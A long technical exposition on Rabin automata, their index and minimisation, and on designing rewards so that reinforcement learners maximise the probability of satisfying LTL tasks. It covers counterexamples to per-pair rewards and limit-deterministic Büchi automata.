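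| Dock automaton: stay and roam both recur | all four: accept; below it, {stay, leave, return} and {leave, return, roam}: reject | [0, 1] | impossible | possible | 4 |

The last column follows from a construction in which each new state consists of an old state and a leaf of that state's part of the tree. When the automaton takes a transition, it climbs from the current leaf to the lowest loop that contains the transition, and the level of that loop gives the parity number. It then moves to the next branch below that loop and descends to a leaf.

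For the masts, the construction gives the betting automaton, and the two leaves are the two bets. If the current leaf contains the transition, the automaton stays there and the parity number is 2. Otherwise it goes up to the root, which gives the number 1, and then down to the other leaf.

The construction is optimal only among automata made by duplicating states of the original. Casares and colleagues give a Muller automaton for which the construction produces four states, although three are enough to recognize the language.

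The tree can be very large. Casares and Mascle prove in *The Complexity of Simplifying ω-Automata through the Alternating Cycle Decomposition* that its number of nodes is at most the number of states times the size of the corresponding tree for the acceptance condition alone, treated as a one-state automaton. Given that second tree, they compute the decomposition in polynomial time.

But a condition with m pairs on 2m transitions can have a tree with m! leaves, which is more than 3.6 million for ten pairs. The tree can also be much larger than an explicit list of accepting loops. One family in the paper has n accepting sets and a tree of 4 · 3ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 nodes, which is 78,731 for n = 10. For explicit lists, merging nodes that contain the same loop gives a version that has polynomial size and still shows the parity index, but for Rabin pairs the merged version can still have 2ᵐ nodes.

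### Fewer pairs on the same automaton

An owner who does not want more states may still want to remove redundant pairs. How hard this is depends on whether the automaton's structure matters.

For a Rabin condition on its own, or equivalently for a one-state automaton, Casares and Mascle find the smallest number of pairs in polynomial time. Their algorithm builds a new list of pairs:

1. Find a set S of transitions that the old condition accepts and the new pairs do not, such that no larger set has this property.
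2. Find the largest subset T of S that the old condition rejects. There is only one, because a union of rejected sets is rejected.
3. Add a pair whose Fin contains every transition outside S and whose Inf contains every transition outside T.
4. Repeat until the new pairs accept everything that the old condition accepts.

The new pair accepts exactly the subsets of S that are not contained in T. To find T, the algorithm starts with S and looks for an old pair that accepts the current set. It removes that pair's Inf transitions and repeats until no pair accepts what is left.

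The result has as few pairs as possible because no pair in any equivalent condition can accept two of the chosen sets. Casares and Mascle argue that the union of two chosen sets is always rejected. This is false when one set contains the other, but a single pair still cannot accept both, because the rejected set T for the larger set lies between them.

Suppose a translator gives the one-state mast automaton a redundant third pair for FG(g0 ∧ g1). The algorithm first chooses S = {only g0, both} and then S = {only g1, both}, with an empty T each time, and stops with two pairs. It removes the redundant pair but cannot reach the index, which would require a second state.

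For an automaton with more states, finding the smallest number of pairs is NP-complete, even if the alternating cycle decomposition is part of the input. Casares and Mascle prove this by a reduction from graph colouring. We can picture the graph as a building whose rooms are the vertices and whose doorways are the edges. The robot can step from a room into any of that room's doorways, and from a doorway it can go back or through to the other room. It must eventually stop changing rooms, but it may keep stepping into doorways and back. The automaton's states record only which room or doorway the robot is in.

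The smallest number of pairs possible on this automaton equals the smallest number of colours needed to paint the rooms so that rooms sharing a doorway have different colours.

- If we have such a colouring, one pair per colour is enough. Its Fin contains every transition except those between a room of that colour and its doorways. A robot that eventually uses only the remaining transitions cannot change rooms, because every doorway leads to a room of another colour.
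- Conversely, two rooms that share a doorway need different pairs. A pair that accepted both the robot that stays with one room and the robot that stays with the other would also accept a robot that goes back and forth between them.

Three rooms that all adjoin one another need three pairs, but a row of rooms of any length needs two. The Rabin index is 1 for every building, because if each doorway has two states to record which room the robot came from, a single pair can forbid the transitions that lead out on the other side.

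A related question, whether a deterministic Rabin automaton can also carry a parity condition for its language, can be decided in polynomial time. In *Parityizing Rabin and Streett*, Boker, Kupferman and Steinitz prove that it can if it can also carry a Streett condition for that language. Given a Rabin automaton, their algorithm either builds the parity condition or shows that none exists. It removes the states that no accepting run visits infinitely often, splits the rest into components, and looks in each for a pair whose Fin set is now empty. It then removes the states from which that pair guarantees success and repeats the process on what remains.

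If this succeeds, the method of Carton and Maceiras reduces the parity numbers to the minimum, and converting them to pairs gives a number of pairs equal to the index. On the mast automaton, the same idea applied to transitions removes "neither" and then stops, because one Fin set still contains "only g1" and the other still contains "only g0".

### The price in states

Reaching the index can therefore require more states. Krishnan and colleagues convert a deterministic Rabin automaton with n states and h pairs into one with k pairs and O(n · hᵏ) states, where k is the index. For m masts, this bound is O(m), which matches the m states of the betting automaton. If k is 1, the number of states grows at most in proportion to the number of pairs removed.

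A language with a deterministic Büchi automaton never requires new states, but the masts show that a co-Büchi language can.

Many translators produce a parity automaton instead, partly because solvers for two-player games handle parity conditions well. *Index appearance record for transforming Rabin automata into parity automata* keeps an ordered list of the pairs of any Rabin automaton, like the list already used for strong-fairness demands, and moves pair i to the front whenever the run uses a transition in Finᵢ. For n states and k pairs, the result has at most n · k! states and 2k + 1 parity numbers.

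With two masts there are two orderings of the pairs, and the last pair in the ordering is the current candidate for the pair that the run will satisfy. The paper also shows that factorial growth is unavoidable in general, since there are languages with Rabin automata of O(n) states and O(n) pairs for which every deterministic parity automaton has at least n! states.

In practice, choosing a starting order that the run can return to often reduces the size, since a bad initial order adds states that the run visits at most once. Treating each strongly connected component separately, and tracking only the pairs whose Inf occurs in it, often reduces the size too.

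The construction based on the alternating cycle decomposition also uses information about which loops the automaton has. Spot 2.10 and Owl 21.0, two libraries for ω-automata, implement it, and the programs ltlsynt and Strix, which design controllers from LTL formulas, use it. In the tests that Casares and Mascle cite, it was the fastest conversion method and produced the smallest parity automata.

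The better choice for a planner depends on the sizes involved. Replacing the one-state mast automaton with the betting automaton saves one search for end components but can double the size of the product.

### Finding the smallest automaton

An automaton with as few pairs as possible may still have more states than it needs, and removing the extra states is hard even at the lowest levels of the hierarchy. Minimisation was already known to be NP-complete for deterministic Büchi and co-Büchi automata that mark states. Abu Radi and Ehlers prove in *Characterizing the Polynomial-Time Minimizable ω-Automata* (2025) that it is also NP-hard for deterministic co-Büchi automata that mark transitions, which include the betting automaton.

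Co-Büchi automata are easier to minimise if they may guess in a limited way. An automaton is history-deterministic if its guesses can be resolved from the letters read so far, whatever comes next. Abu Radi and Kupferman gave a polynomial-time algorithm that minimises history-deterministic co-Büchi automata with acceptance marked on transitions. According to *Rerailing Automata* (2025), such automata can replace deterministic co-Büchi automata when checking MDPs.

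This advantage does not extend to Büchi conditions. Abu Radi and Ehlers show that history-deterministic Büchi automata are NP-hard to minimise even with marked transitions, so guessing from the past does not by itself make minimisation easy. *Rerailing Automata* seeks a broader class that includes all deterministic parity automata, and so covers every Rabin index, but still allows minimisation in polynomial time.

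## Turning Rabin pairs into rewards, and how it fails

The planning algorithm needs the set of possible transitions in the world to find the end components, and it needs the transition probabilities for its linear program. An agent without this information can use reinforcement learning. It receives a number, the reward, after each step and adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

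There are two common ways to combine the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … of an endless run. The discounted reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The average reward is the long-run mean reward per step. In a finite MDP, a policy that maximizes the discounted reward for every γ close enough to 1 also maximizes the average reward.

The designer has to choose rewards so that the policies most likely to complete the task receive the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that rewards on the world's own transitions are not enough, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that waits after its visit gets the same average reward as one that waits without ever visiting. Designers therefore usually attach the rewards to the product MDP.

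### One reward function per pair

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived rewards directly from the Rabin pairs. For each pair (Finᵢ, Infᵢ) they define a separate reward function on the product:

- −R₋ for a transition in Finᵢ
- R₊ for a transition in Infᵢ
- 0 for any other transition

Here R₋ and R₊ are positive numbers. Hahn and colleagues use this version, which is for marked transitions, and a transition in both sets gets the penalty. Sadigh and colleagues mark states instead.

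The agent learns one policy for each pair. The designer then checks each policy by finding the sets of product states in which its runs can settle and testing them against the Rabin condition. Sadigh and colleagues claim that if some policy completes the task with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximizes the discounted reward does so too, provided that the penalty is large enough and γ is close enough to 1. The large penalty is meant to stop Fin from recurring, and the high discount factor is meant to make it worthwhile to reach Inf repeatedly.

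Any algorithm that maximizes reward can be used. The one in the paper estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each action has led to each outcome. Product states with the same world state share their counts, because the automaton doesn't affect how the world changes. If the robot breaks a safety rule, the automaton enters a trap state from which the robot can never earn a bonus. The algorithm therefore resets the automaton to its initial state, and the robot continues from where it is.

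In the first of two experiments, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid must visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C. Each action gives a diagonal direction, but the robot moves at most one cell per step, either horizontally or vertically. For example, the action "upper right" moves it one cell right with probability 0.4, moves it one cell up with probability 0.4, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. The product has 150 states. The robot acted at random for 600 trials of 200 steps each, with a bonus and a penalty of 500 and γ = 0.98. The algorithm converged to a policy that completes the task. In some cells, the policy's action depends on the automaton's state.

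The second experiment controls the traffic lights at two intersections. The queues on two of the four roads must eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer, and the queues on the other two must drop to 10 or fewer infinitely often. One of the lights must also stay red for at least three 15-second steps whenever it turns red, which gives pedestrians time to cross. The world has 320 states and the automaton has 37, so the product has 11,840.

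A controller that changed the lights on a fixed cycle left one queue above 30. A policy computed from estimated traffic data did better but still failed. Further learning on the true traffic model produced a controller that often met the requirements in simulation, though a finite simulation can only suggest success at such a task.

Both automata have a single acceptance pair. Each task combines recurrence, persistence and safety requirements with "and", which never requires a second pair. The experiments therefore could not test the claim for tasks with several pairs.

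### One policy may need several pairs

The proof of the claim relies on a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues state without proof. According to this proposition, a policy succeeds with probability 1 exactly when the same pair is satisfied wherever the run may settle. This condition is too strong, because a policy may by chance reach either an end component that satisfies only the first pair or one that satisfies only the second. The policy then succeeds with probability 1, although neither pair is satisfied in both.

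Hahn and colleagues use this gap to build a counterexample with four cells. The task is (FG g0 ∨ FG g1) ∧ G ¬b, so the robot must eventually stay in range of one of two radio masts and never enter a cell labelled b. In each cell the robot can rest, which keeps it there, or go, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p, where 0 < p < 1.

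| Cell | Label | Result of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | none | (0, 1) with probability p; (1, 0) with 1 − p |
| (0, 1) | g0 | (0, 0) with probability p; (1, 1) with 1 − p |
| (1, 0) | g1 | (1, 1) with probability p; (0, 0) with 1 − p |
| (1, 1) | b | the task has already failed |

The robot should go once and then rest. It ends up in range of one mast or the other and succeeds with probability 1.

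The automaton in the example has one pair per mast. Suppose the robot learns from the pair for g0 and its first move takes it to (1, 0). Resting there would complete the task, but each step brings the penalty R₋ because g0 does not hold. The robot therefore goes again to try to return to the start and reach (0, 1), at the risk of entering the forbidden cell.

Let x be the probability that it reaches (0, 1) from the start. It gets there directly with probability p. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, it is in (1, 0), from which it returns to the start with probability 1 − p. So

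x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/(2 − p).

With the pair for g1, the robot wants to reach (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1), from which it returns to the start with probability p. Its chance of success y satisfies

y = (1 − p) + p²y, which gives y = (1 − p) / (1 − p²) = 1/(1 + p).

For p = 1/2, both policies succeed with probability 2/3. Neither succeeds with probability 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1, and using these policies to estimate the best success probability would underestimate it. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because even without one, resting in range of the "wrong" mast would earn nothing, while going again would offer a chance of a permanent bonus.

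Hahn and colleagues report that Hiromoto and Ushio's 2015 extension of the method can also miss the optimal policy and underestimate the probability of success.

### The masts need only one pair

Hahn and colleagues describe the objective in this example as having Rabin index 2. Their automaton has two pairs, but the language has index 1, because FG g0 ∨ FG g1 has index 1 and joining it by "and" to a safety requirement leaves the index at 1. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same lead author, supports this. For the very similar language "a forever or b forever", it gives a parity automaton with only two priorities, whose acceptance condition is equivalent to a co-Büchi condition.

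We can therefore test whether the betting automaton, which has one pair and bets on one mast at a time, repairs the example. We add a trap state for b and put its transitions in Fin along with the lost bets. Every other transition earns R₊. The automaton starts by betting on g0 and loses that bet at once, because no mast is in range at the start. If the robot then goes once and rests, there are two possible outcomes:

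| Cell in which the robot rests | Probability | Bets lost in total | Reward per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | p | 2 | R₊ |
| (1, 0) | 1 − p | 1 | R₊ |

The average reward is R₊, the highest possible. A policy that fixes one action for each product state can earn this average only if, with probability 1, it eventually stops losing bets and never enters the trap. Every such policy that earns it therefore completes the task with probability 1, so the example no longer contradicts the claim.

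The same reasoning applies to any task that has a deterministic co-Büchi automaton, provided that some policy completes the task with probability 1. The learner fails on the original automaton because the designer scored two pairs separately, when adding states would have reduced them to one.

### A counterexample with index 2

Extra states cannot reduce the number of pairs below the index, so a task of index 2 is a better test. One such task is GF b ∨ FG d, which requires b to hold infinitely often or d to hold forever from some point on. It is equivalent to the strong fairness condition GF ¬d → GF b.

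The robot first moves, with probability 1/2 each, to region X, where d always holds and b never does, or to region Y, where b always holds and d never does. In either region it can stay forever or gamble. A gamble takes it to the other region with probability 1/2 and to a trap, where neither b nor d ever holds, with probability 1/2.

A one-state automaton with two pairs can express the task. In the pair for GF b, Fin is empty and Inf contains the transitions that read a letter with b. In the pair for FG d, Fin contains the transitions that read a letter without d, and Inf contains every transition. The table shows the average rewards.

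| Policy | Success probability | Average reward, pair for GF b | Average reward, pair for FG d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both regions | 1 | R₊/2 | R₊/2 − R₋/2 |
| Gamble in X, stay in Y | 3/4 | 3R₊/4 | −R₋ |
| Stay in X, gamble in Y | 3/4 | 0 | 3R₊/4 − R₋/4 |
| Gamble in both regions | 0 | 0 | −R₋ |

The robot always succeeds if it stays where the coin sends it. But the pair for GF b gives no reward in X, so a robot that learns from that pair gambles in X. The pair for FG d penalizes every step in Y, so a robot that learns from it gambles in Y. Each learned policy succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

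No choice of R₊, R₋ or γ changes this. In X, staying earns nothing from the pair for GF b, while a gamble may lead to a permanent bonus. In Y, staying brings the penalty R₋ at every step under the pair for FG d. A gamble brings the same penalty on the first step, and after that the robot does no worse in the trap and better in X.

An automaton with more states can fix the failure in this world. It could record whether d or b appeared first and swap the roles of the two pairs accordingly, so that the first pair checks FG d if d came first and GF b if b came first. The first pair would then reward staying in either region. But if d already held in the room where the robot tosses the coin, the automaton would record "d first" whichever way the coin landed, and the failure would return.

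A similar world exists for every deterministic Rabin automaton that expresses the task. Because the index is 2, the automaton has an accepting loop inside a rejecting loop inside another accepting loop. We can design a world that brings the automaton to a state on the smallest loop before the coin toss, then produces the letters of one accepting loop on heads and those of the other on tails. The robot succeeds either way, but no single pair accepts both loops. With the masts, by contrast, the betting automaton's single pair accepts every successful outcome in every world.

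### Frequent success and certain success

Rewards can also mislead a learner when there is only one pair. In another example by Hahn and colleagues, the task is G ¬blue ∧ GF green. It has a deterministic Büchi automaton, so Fin is empty, and each accepting transition earns the same reward, say 1.

The robot has two options at the start. The safe action completes the task with probability 1 but earns a reward only every second step, for an average of 1/2. The risky action leads with probability p to a cell where the robot earns a reward at every step, and with probability 1 − p to a blue cell, where the task fails, so its average reward is p. If p is greater than 1/2, the learner chooses the risky action. With p = 0.9, it gives up certain success for a 90% chance because accepting transitions come twice as often in the cell it hopes to reach.

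The proof by Sadigh and colleagues misses this case because it compares the two policies in a state where the worse one gets stuck and assumes that the better one would earn a positive reward from there. But no policy can earn anything once the robot has entered a blue cell, and the better policy succeeds because it never enters one.

A penalty could repair this example. The transitions in the automaton's trap state can be added to Fin without changing the language, and the safe action then pays better if

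R₋ > (p − 1/2)/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, any penalty above 4 is enough. But suppose the task is just GF green, and the risky action may lock the robot in a room where nothing is green. Failure then consists only of steps without green, which cannot go into Fin because they also occur infinitely often in successful runs.

A better solution is to make the total reward independent of how often green appears. Choose a number β just below 1 and pay (1 − β)βⁿ⁻¹ for the n-th accepting transition, whenever it occurs. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions earns

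(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1,

whether they come at every step or every thousand steps. A run with only m of them earns 1 − βᵐ, which tends to 0 as β approaches 1. The safe action is then worth 1 and the risky one about p.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also choose the discounting together with the rewards. They prove that a policy that maximizes the total discounted reward maximizes the probability of completing the task, and that a learner converges to such a policy without estimating the transition probabilities. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) extends this kind of reward to one Rabin pair with a nonempty Fin.

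Sometimes the owner does care about average reward, but only as a second priority. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) treats this case for "absolute liveness" tasks, such as GF dock, where adding any finite history before a successful run leaves it successful. The agent first maximizes the probability of completing the task and then the average of a separate reward. A policy with finite memory may get close to the best average without reaching it. In one example, staying in a single state gives the maximum average of 1 but fails the task. For any k, another policy completes the task with probability 1 and has an average of k/(k + 2). This approaches 1 as k grows, but no finite-memory policy that completes the task with probability 1 reaches it. A policy with unlimited memory can, by leaving the maximum-reward state infinitely often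 but less and less frequently.

### Can a better reward handle several pairs?

*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* proves that there is no general way to build a single reward function that takes all the pairs of a deterministic Rabin automaton into account, instead of rewarding each pair separately. The result covers rewards that depend only on the automaton's transition and on parameters that the designer may tune to the world. The proof assumes that if two policies are optimal, choosing between them at random at each step is also optimal.

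The one-state automaton for FG g0 ∨ FG g1 shows the difficulty. A reward on this automaton can depend only on the letter, so let r₀ be the reward when only g0 holds and r₁ the reward when only g1 holds. A coin toss sends the robot to one of two buildings:

- In the west building it can rest in a room with only g1 or keep going back and forth between that room and a corridor with only g0, where it cannot rest.
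- In the east building it can rest in a room with only g0 or keep going back and forth between that room and a corridor with only g1, where it cannot rest.

Resting completes the task in both buildings, and going back and forth forever fails it. But if r₀ is at least r₁, going back and forth in the west building yields at least as much reward as resting. If r₁ is at least r₀, the same is true in the east building. So no choice of the two rewards makes resting the better option in both buildings.

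This argument works for both discounted and average rewards, but the paper's general proof does not fully cover average rewards because its assumption about random mixtures fails for them. Suppose a robot earns 1 for staying in either of two rooms and 0 for changing rooms. "Always go to the left room" and "always go to the right room" both have the optimal average of 1. If the robot tosses a coin at every step to choose between these policies, it changes rooms half the time and averages only 1/2.

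The paper also gives an intuitive reason for the result. If a reward worked for every Rabin condition, an agent trained on its negative would learn to violate the condition with a policy that needs no memory beyond the product state. But violating a Rabin condition means satisfying a Streett condition, which can require more memory.

Parity conditions avoid this obstacle because the complement of a parity condition is also a parity condition. According to *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, rewards based only on the automaton's transitions work for deterministic parity automata. The betting automaton is a deterministic parity automaton.

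The task GF b ∨ FG d has a parity automaton with a single state. We number a step 0 if b holds, 1 if neither b nor d holds, and 2 if only d holds. The following reward works for a small enough ε. A step with number j ends the learning episode with probability εʲ⁺¹. If the episode ends there, the robot earns 1 if j is even and nothing if j is odd. Steps with lower numbers are much more likely to end the episode, so the lowest recurring number almost always determines the result.

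In the coin-toss world, a robot that stays in X or Y eventually earns 1 unless the episode ends at the first step, which happens with probability ε². Staying is therefore worth 1 − ε², while gambling from either region is worth about 1/2. The robot learns to stay in whichever region it is in, although the task has index 2 and the automaton still has one state.

The drawback is that rewards can be very rare. With ε = 0.01, a robot in region X waits a million steps on average for the episode to end. In *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) also note that parity automata have drawbacks in reinforcement learning, and they recommend Büchi automata whose limited guessing is safe in MDPs.

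## How limited guessing replaces extra pairs in MDPs

A learner that commits to one Rabin pair at the start may choose the wrong one, because chance can later take it to a part of the MDP where it can satisfy only a different pair. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) lets the learner see where it has ended up before it chooses. The automaton may guess at first, but it is deterministic once it can use an accepting transition.

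### One copy for waiting and one for each pair

In *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*, Hahn and colleagues turn any deterministic Rabin automaton with n states and k pairs into an LDBA. They mark states, but the construction also works with marked transitions:

1. Make k + 1 copies of the automaton, numbered 0 to k, and start in copy 0.
2. Keep all the transitions in copy 0, but make none of them accepting.
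3. In copy i, for each i from 1 to k, delete the transitions in Finᵢ and make those in Infᵢ accepting.
4. At each letter, let a run in copy 0 either stay there or jump to the matching state of another copy. No transition leads back.

The result has n(k + 1) states, plus a rejecting trap if every state must have a transition for every letter.

The new automaton accepts the same words as the old one. If the Rabin run satisfies pair i, it eventually stops using Finᵢ, and a jump to copy i after that gives an accepting run. Conversely, an accepting run eventually stays in some copy i, where it uses Infᵢ infinitely often and never uses Finᵢ.

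The task GF b ∨ FG d, which has index 2, has a Rabin automaton with one state and two pairs. Its LDBA therefore has three states:

| State | Letters it can read | Accepting transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 0 | all | none |
| Copy 1, for GF b | all | those that read b |
| Copy 2, for FG d | those with d | all |

In the coin-toss world from the index-2 counterexample, the robot can stay in copy 0 until the coin lands. It then jumps to copy 2 if it is in region X, where d always holds, or to copy 1 if it is in region Y, where b always holds. This strategy succeeds with probability 1, whereas learning from either pair alone gave 3/4.

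### Why waiting costs nothing

In the product of an MDP with this LDBA, the agent chooses the jump along with its own action. Let p be the best probability of completing the task. No policy in the product can exceed p, since a product never overstates the success probability. The following policy achieves p:

1. Stay in copy 0 and follow an optimal policy for the original Rabin automaton until the run reaches an end component that contains a transition in some Infᵢ and none in Finᵢ.
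2. Take an action of that component and jump to copy i at the same time.
3. Stay in the component forever and keep using a transition in Infᵢ.

The planning algorithm for Rabin automata showed that an agent can reach such components with probability p. After the jump, the agent never needs a deleted transition, and with probability 1 it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The guess is safe because the agent controls which transitions recur once it is in the component, whereas an opponent could wait for the jump and then change which transitions recur.

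In an MDP, every ω-regular task is therefore a Büchi task, whatever its Rabin index. Replacing the k pairs multiplies the number of states by at most k + 1, not counting the trap state.

Limit-determinism alone is not enough. The automaton that had to guess "heads" or "tails" before the toss is also limit-deterministic, since it is deterministic after its one guess. It fails because it must guess on the letter "start" and cannot jump later.

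Guessing can also save states. For ten strong-fairness demands of the form GF aᵢ → GF bᵢ, the deterministic automaton that keeps the demands in a list has 10! = 3,628,800 states and 11 pairs. An LDBA can instead have one waiting state and a separate part for each set J of demands. The part for J waits in turn for the bᵢ of each demand in J, to check that they all recur, and cannot read aᵢ for any demand outside J. The agent jumps from the waiting state to one of these parts once it knows which of the b's will recur. For k demands, the LDBA has k · 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 2 states, or 5,122 for ten.

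A designer can also start from a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, as Hahn and colleagues did in 2018. The first part of their LDBA tracks the set of states that the original automaton could be in. The jump selects a subset S of these states. The LDBA then tracks both S and S′, where S′ contains the states in S that some run has reached through an accepting transition since the last reset. When S′ equals S, the LDBA takes an accepting transition and resets S′ to the empty set. This "breakpoint" test checks that accepting transitions belong to runs that continue, which simple set-tracking does not do.

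If the original automaton has n states, the LDBA has at most 3ⁿ, while some languages require n! states in a deterministic Rabin automaton. The worst-case size of an LDBA built from an LTL formula is still doubly exponential.

### A reward that ends the run

In Hahn and colleagues' scheme, each time the automaton takes an accepting transition, the run ends in success with probability 1 − ζ, and the learner receives a reward of 1 if it does. Otherwise the run continues. There are no other rewards and no discounting. The reward of (1 − β)βⁿ⁻¹ for the n-th accepting transition, described earlier, is the expected reward for that transition under this scheme with β = ζ.

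Take a policy with one action per product state. Let a be its probability of completing the task, and let r be the probability that it earns the reward. With probability 1, a run settles in a part of the product that it never leaves. If accepting transitions recur there, the run eventually ends in success, since it survives n of them with probability only ζⁿ. If they do not recur, the learner can earn the reward only on the way there. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. Then

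a ≤ r ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

There are only finitely many such policies. Let δ be the gap between the best success probability and the next best, and let f_max be the largest value of f for any policy. If

(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ,

a policy that is not optimal earns less than a + δ, which is at most the best success probability. An optimal policy earns at least that much, so the learner prefers it.

Suppose the robot has two policies. The first succeeds with probability 0.9 and uses no accepting transition before it settles. The second uses 50 accepting transitions and then succeeds with probability 0.8. With ζ = 0.9, the first policy earns 0.9 and the second earns 1 − 0.2ζ⁵⁰, or about 0.999, so the learner chooses the second even though it is less likely to succeed. The bound requires ζ to be above 0.998, although anything above about 0.987 is enough here. A designer who doesn't know the world can't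 calculate δ or f_max, so they have to find a suitable ζ by experiment.

If some policy completes the task with probability 1, every ζ strictly between 0 and 1 works in theory, because only such policies earn the reward with probability 1.

### The experiments

Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with 3 to 122 world states and automata of 1 to 25 states. The models included both of their counterexamples to pair-by-pair rewards and both tasks that Sadigh and colleagues used. A model checker with full access to the MDP confirmed that the learner found the maximum success probability in every model. In 19 of the models, the maximum is 1, so only the other two, with maxima of 0.5 and 0.823, tested the case in which theory requires a large ζ.

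A model called "deferred" shows that a large ζ can matter in practice even when the maximum is 1. The agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but leads to an end component without any. The second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, ran for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. Each data point averaged five experiments.

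For small ζ, the learner rated the two chains as equally good. A policy that chose between them at random completed the task with probability 0.5. As ζ grew, the estimate for the first chain fell until the learner could tell the chains apart, and the success probability jumped to 1. The estimate reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

Rounding and sampling error can explain this. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, its value for ζ = 0.5 is 1 − 0.5²⁰, or more than 0.999999, while the second chain has a value of exactly 1. But a large ζ makes rewards rare. With ζ = 0.9999, even 80 accepting transitions in a row end in success less than 1% of the time.

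### Two discount factors

Without discounting, Q-learning can get stuck. If the robot waits forever in a room with no accepting transitions, the value v of waiting only has to satisfy v = v. An estimate that starts at 1 therefore never falls to the true value of 0. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this by discounting every step, with two different factors:

| Product state | Reward | Discount factor |
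|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

In the waiting room, the equation becomes v = γv, whose only solution is 0. Both factors approach 1, but γ has to approach it fast enough that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. The value of each policy then tends to its success probability. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, every optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the task once γ is above some threshold.

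Suppose a run visits an accepting state every m steps forever. Its value, measured at an accepting state, is

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γᵐ⁻¹).

With the discount factors used in the experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, this value is 0.99 for m = 10, 0.91 for m = 100 and 0.50 for m = 1,000. Slow tasks therefore need a γ even closer to 1. The scheme with ζ gives all three runs the value 1, but it lacks the discounting that makes the solution unique.

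The experiments used a grid where the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. In the first experiment, the robot had to eventually stay in one of two kinds of safe cell forever and never enter an unsafe one. The LDBA had 4 states and the product had 80. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, the robot had learned to avoid a short route that carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell.

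In the second experiment, the robot had to travel between a baby and a charger forever, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult only if the baby woke up. The robot learned to follow these rules. The LDBA had 47 states and the product had 940. Both tasks have Rabin index 1, so neither experiment tested the method on a task that requires more than one pair.

### Rewards with one constant discount

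*Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) uses a generalised LDBA, which has several accepting sets. To be accepted, a run must visit all of them infinitely often. The learner earns a fixed reward for visiting a set, but nothing for returning to that set until it has visited all the others. The discount factor is a constant between 0 and 1, and may equal 1.

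Bozkurt and colleagues object that an earlier version of this method might not find a policy that succeeds with probability 1, even when one exists. Hasanbeig and colleagues reply to a similar counterexample that their algorithm learns in episodes and allows a discount factor of 1.

This reply does not remove the problem. As in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, a route with a 90% chance of success can earn more than a route that is certain to succeed if it takes the robot round the accepting sets twice as fast. This happens in long episodes and with discount factors close to 1. With a discount factor of 1 and endless episodes, both totals are infinite, so the reward does not distinguish the two routes. A learner with this reward therefore need not maximize the probability of success, contrary to the paper's main theorem.

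The reward for visiting an accepting set depends on which sets the robot has visited recently. If the product state does not include this information, a policy with one action per state may be unable to visit all the sets. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) adds this information to a generalised LDBA and reports better learning than earlier methods.

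In the first experiment by Hasanbeig and colleagues, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid repeatedly photographed a moving target and delivered the pictures to a user. Learning a policy that succeeds with probability 1 took 260,000 episodes and about half an hour. The LDBA had 5 states, while the Rabin automaton they compared it with had 11. But this task has a deterministic Büchi automaton with 6 states if we mark transitions, so most of the saving does not come from guessing.

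When the robot's movements were unreliable, every policy had zero probability of success, because the robot was bound to hit an obstacle eventually. The learner then ran for 800,000 episodes to find a policy that visited as many of the accepting sets as possible. In a third experiment, a version of Pacman, the learner had to eat two pieces of food without touching a ghost. It learned to win in 186,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning with fixed rewards failed.

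The software tool Mungojerrie offers learners a choice of such rewards. *Mungojerrie* (2021) lists the reward schemes in version 1.0 and states that all but one guarantee that maximizing expected return also maximizes the probability of success.

### Which automata are good for MDPs

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) defines the general property that makes guessing safe. An automaton is good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the highest success probability in the product of the two equals the MDP's highest probability of producing a word in the automaton's language. Deterministic automata, history-deterministic automata and suitably constructed LDBAs have this property.

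Other automata are also good for MDPs, and a simulation game can identify some of them. An opponent chooses letters and moves through an automaton B that is good for MDPs. A player answers each move with a move on the same letter in another automaton A for the same language. If the player can always produce an accepting run when the opponent does, A is also good for MDPs, because an agent can copy the player's answers.

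The player may also win a weaker game in which the opponent has to announce which transitions will recur. Suppose A accepts GF a ∨ GF b but must eventually commit to a or b. In the ordinary game, the opponent can repeat a until the player commits to a, and then repeat b forever. In the weaker game, the player waits for the announcement before committing. An agent in an MDP can similarly wait to commit until it is in an end component.

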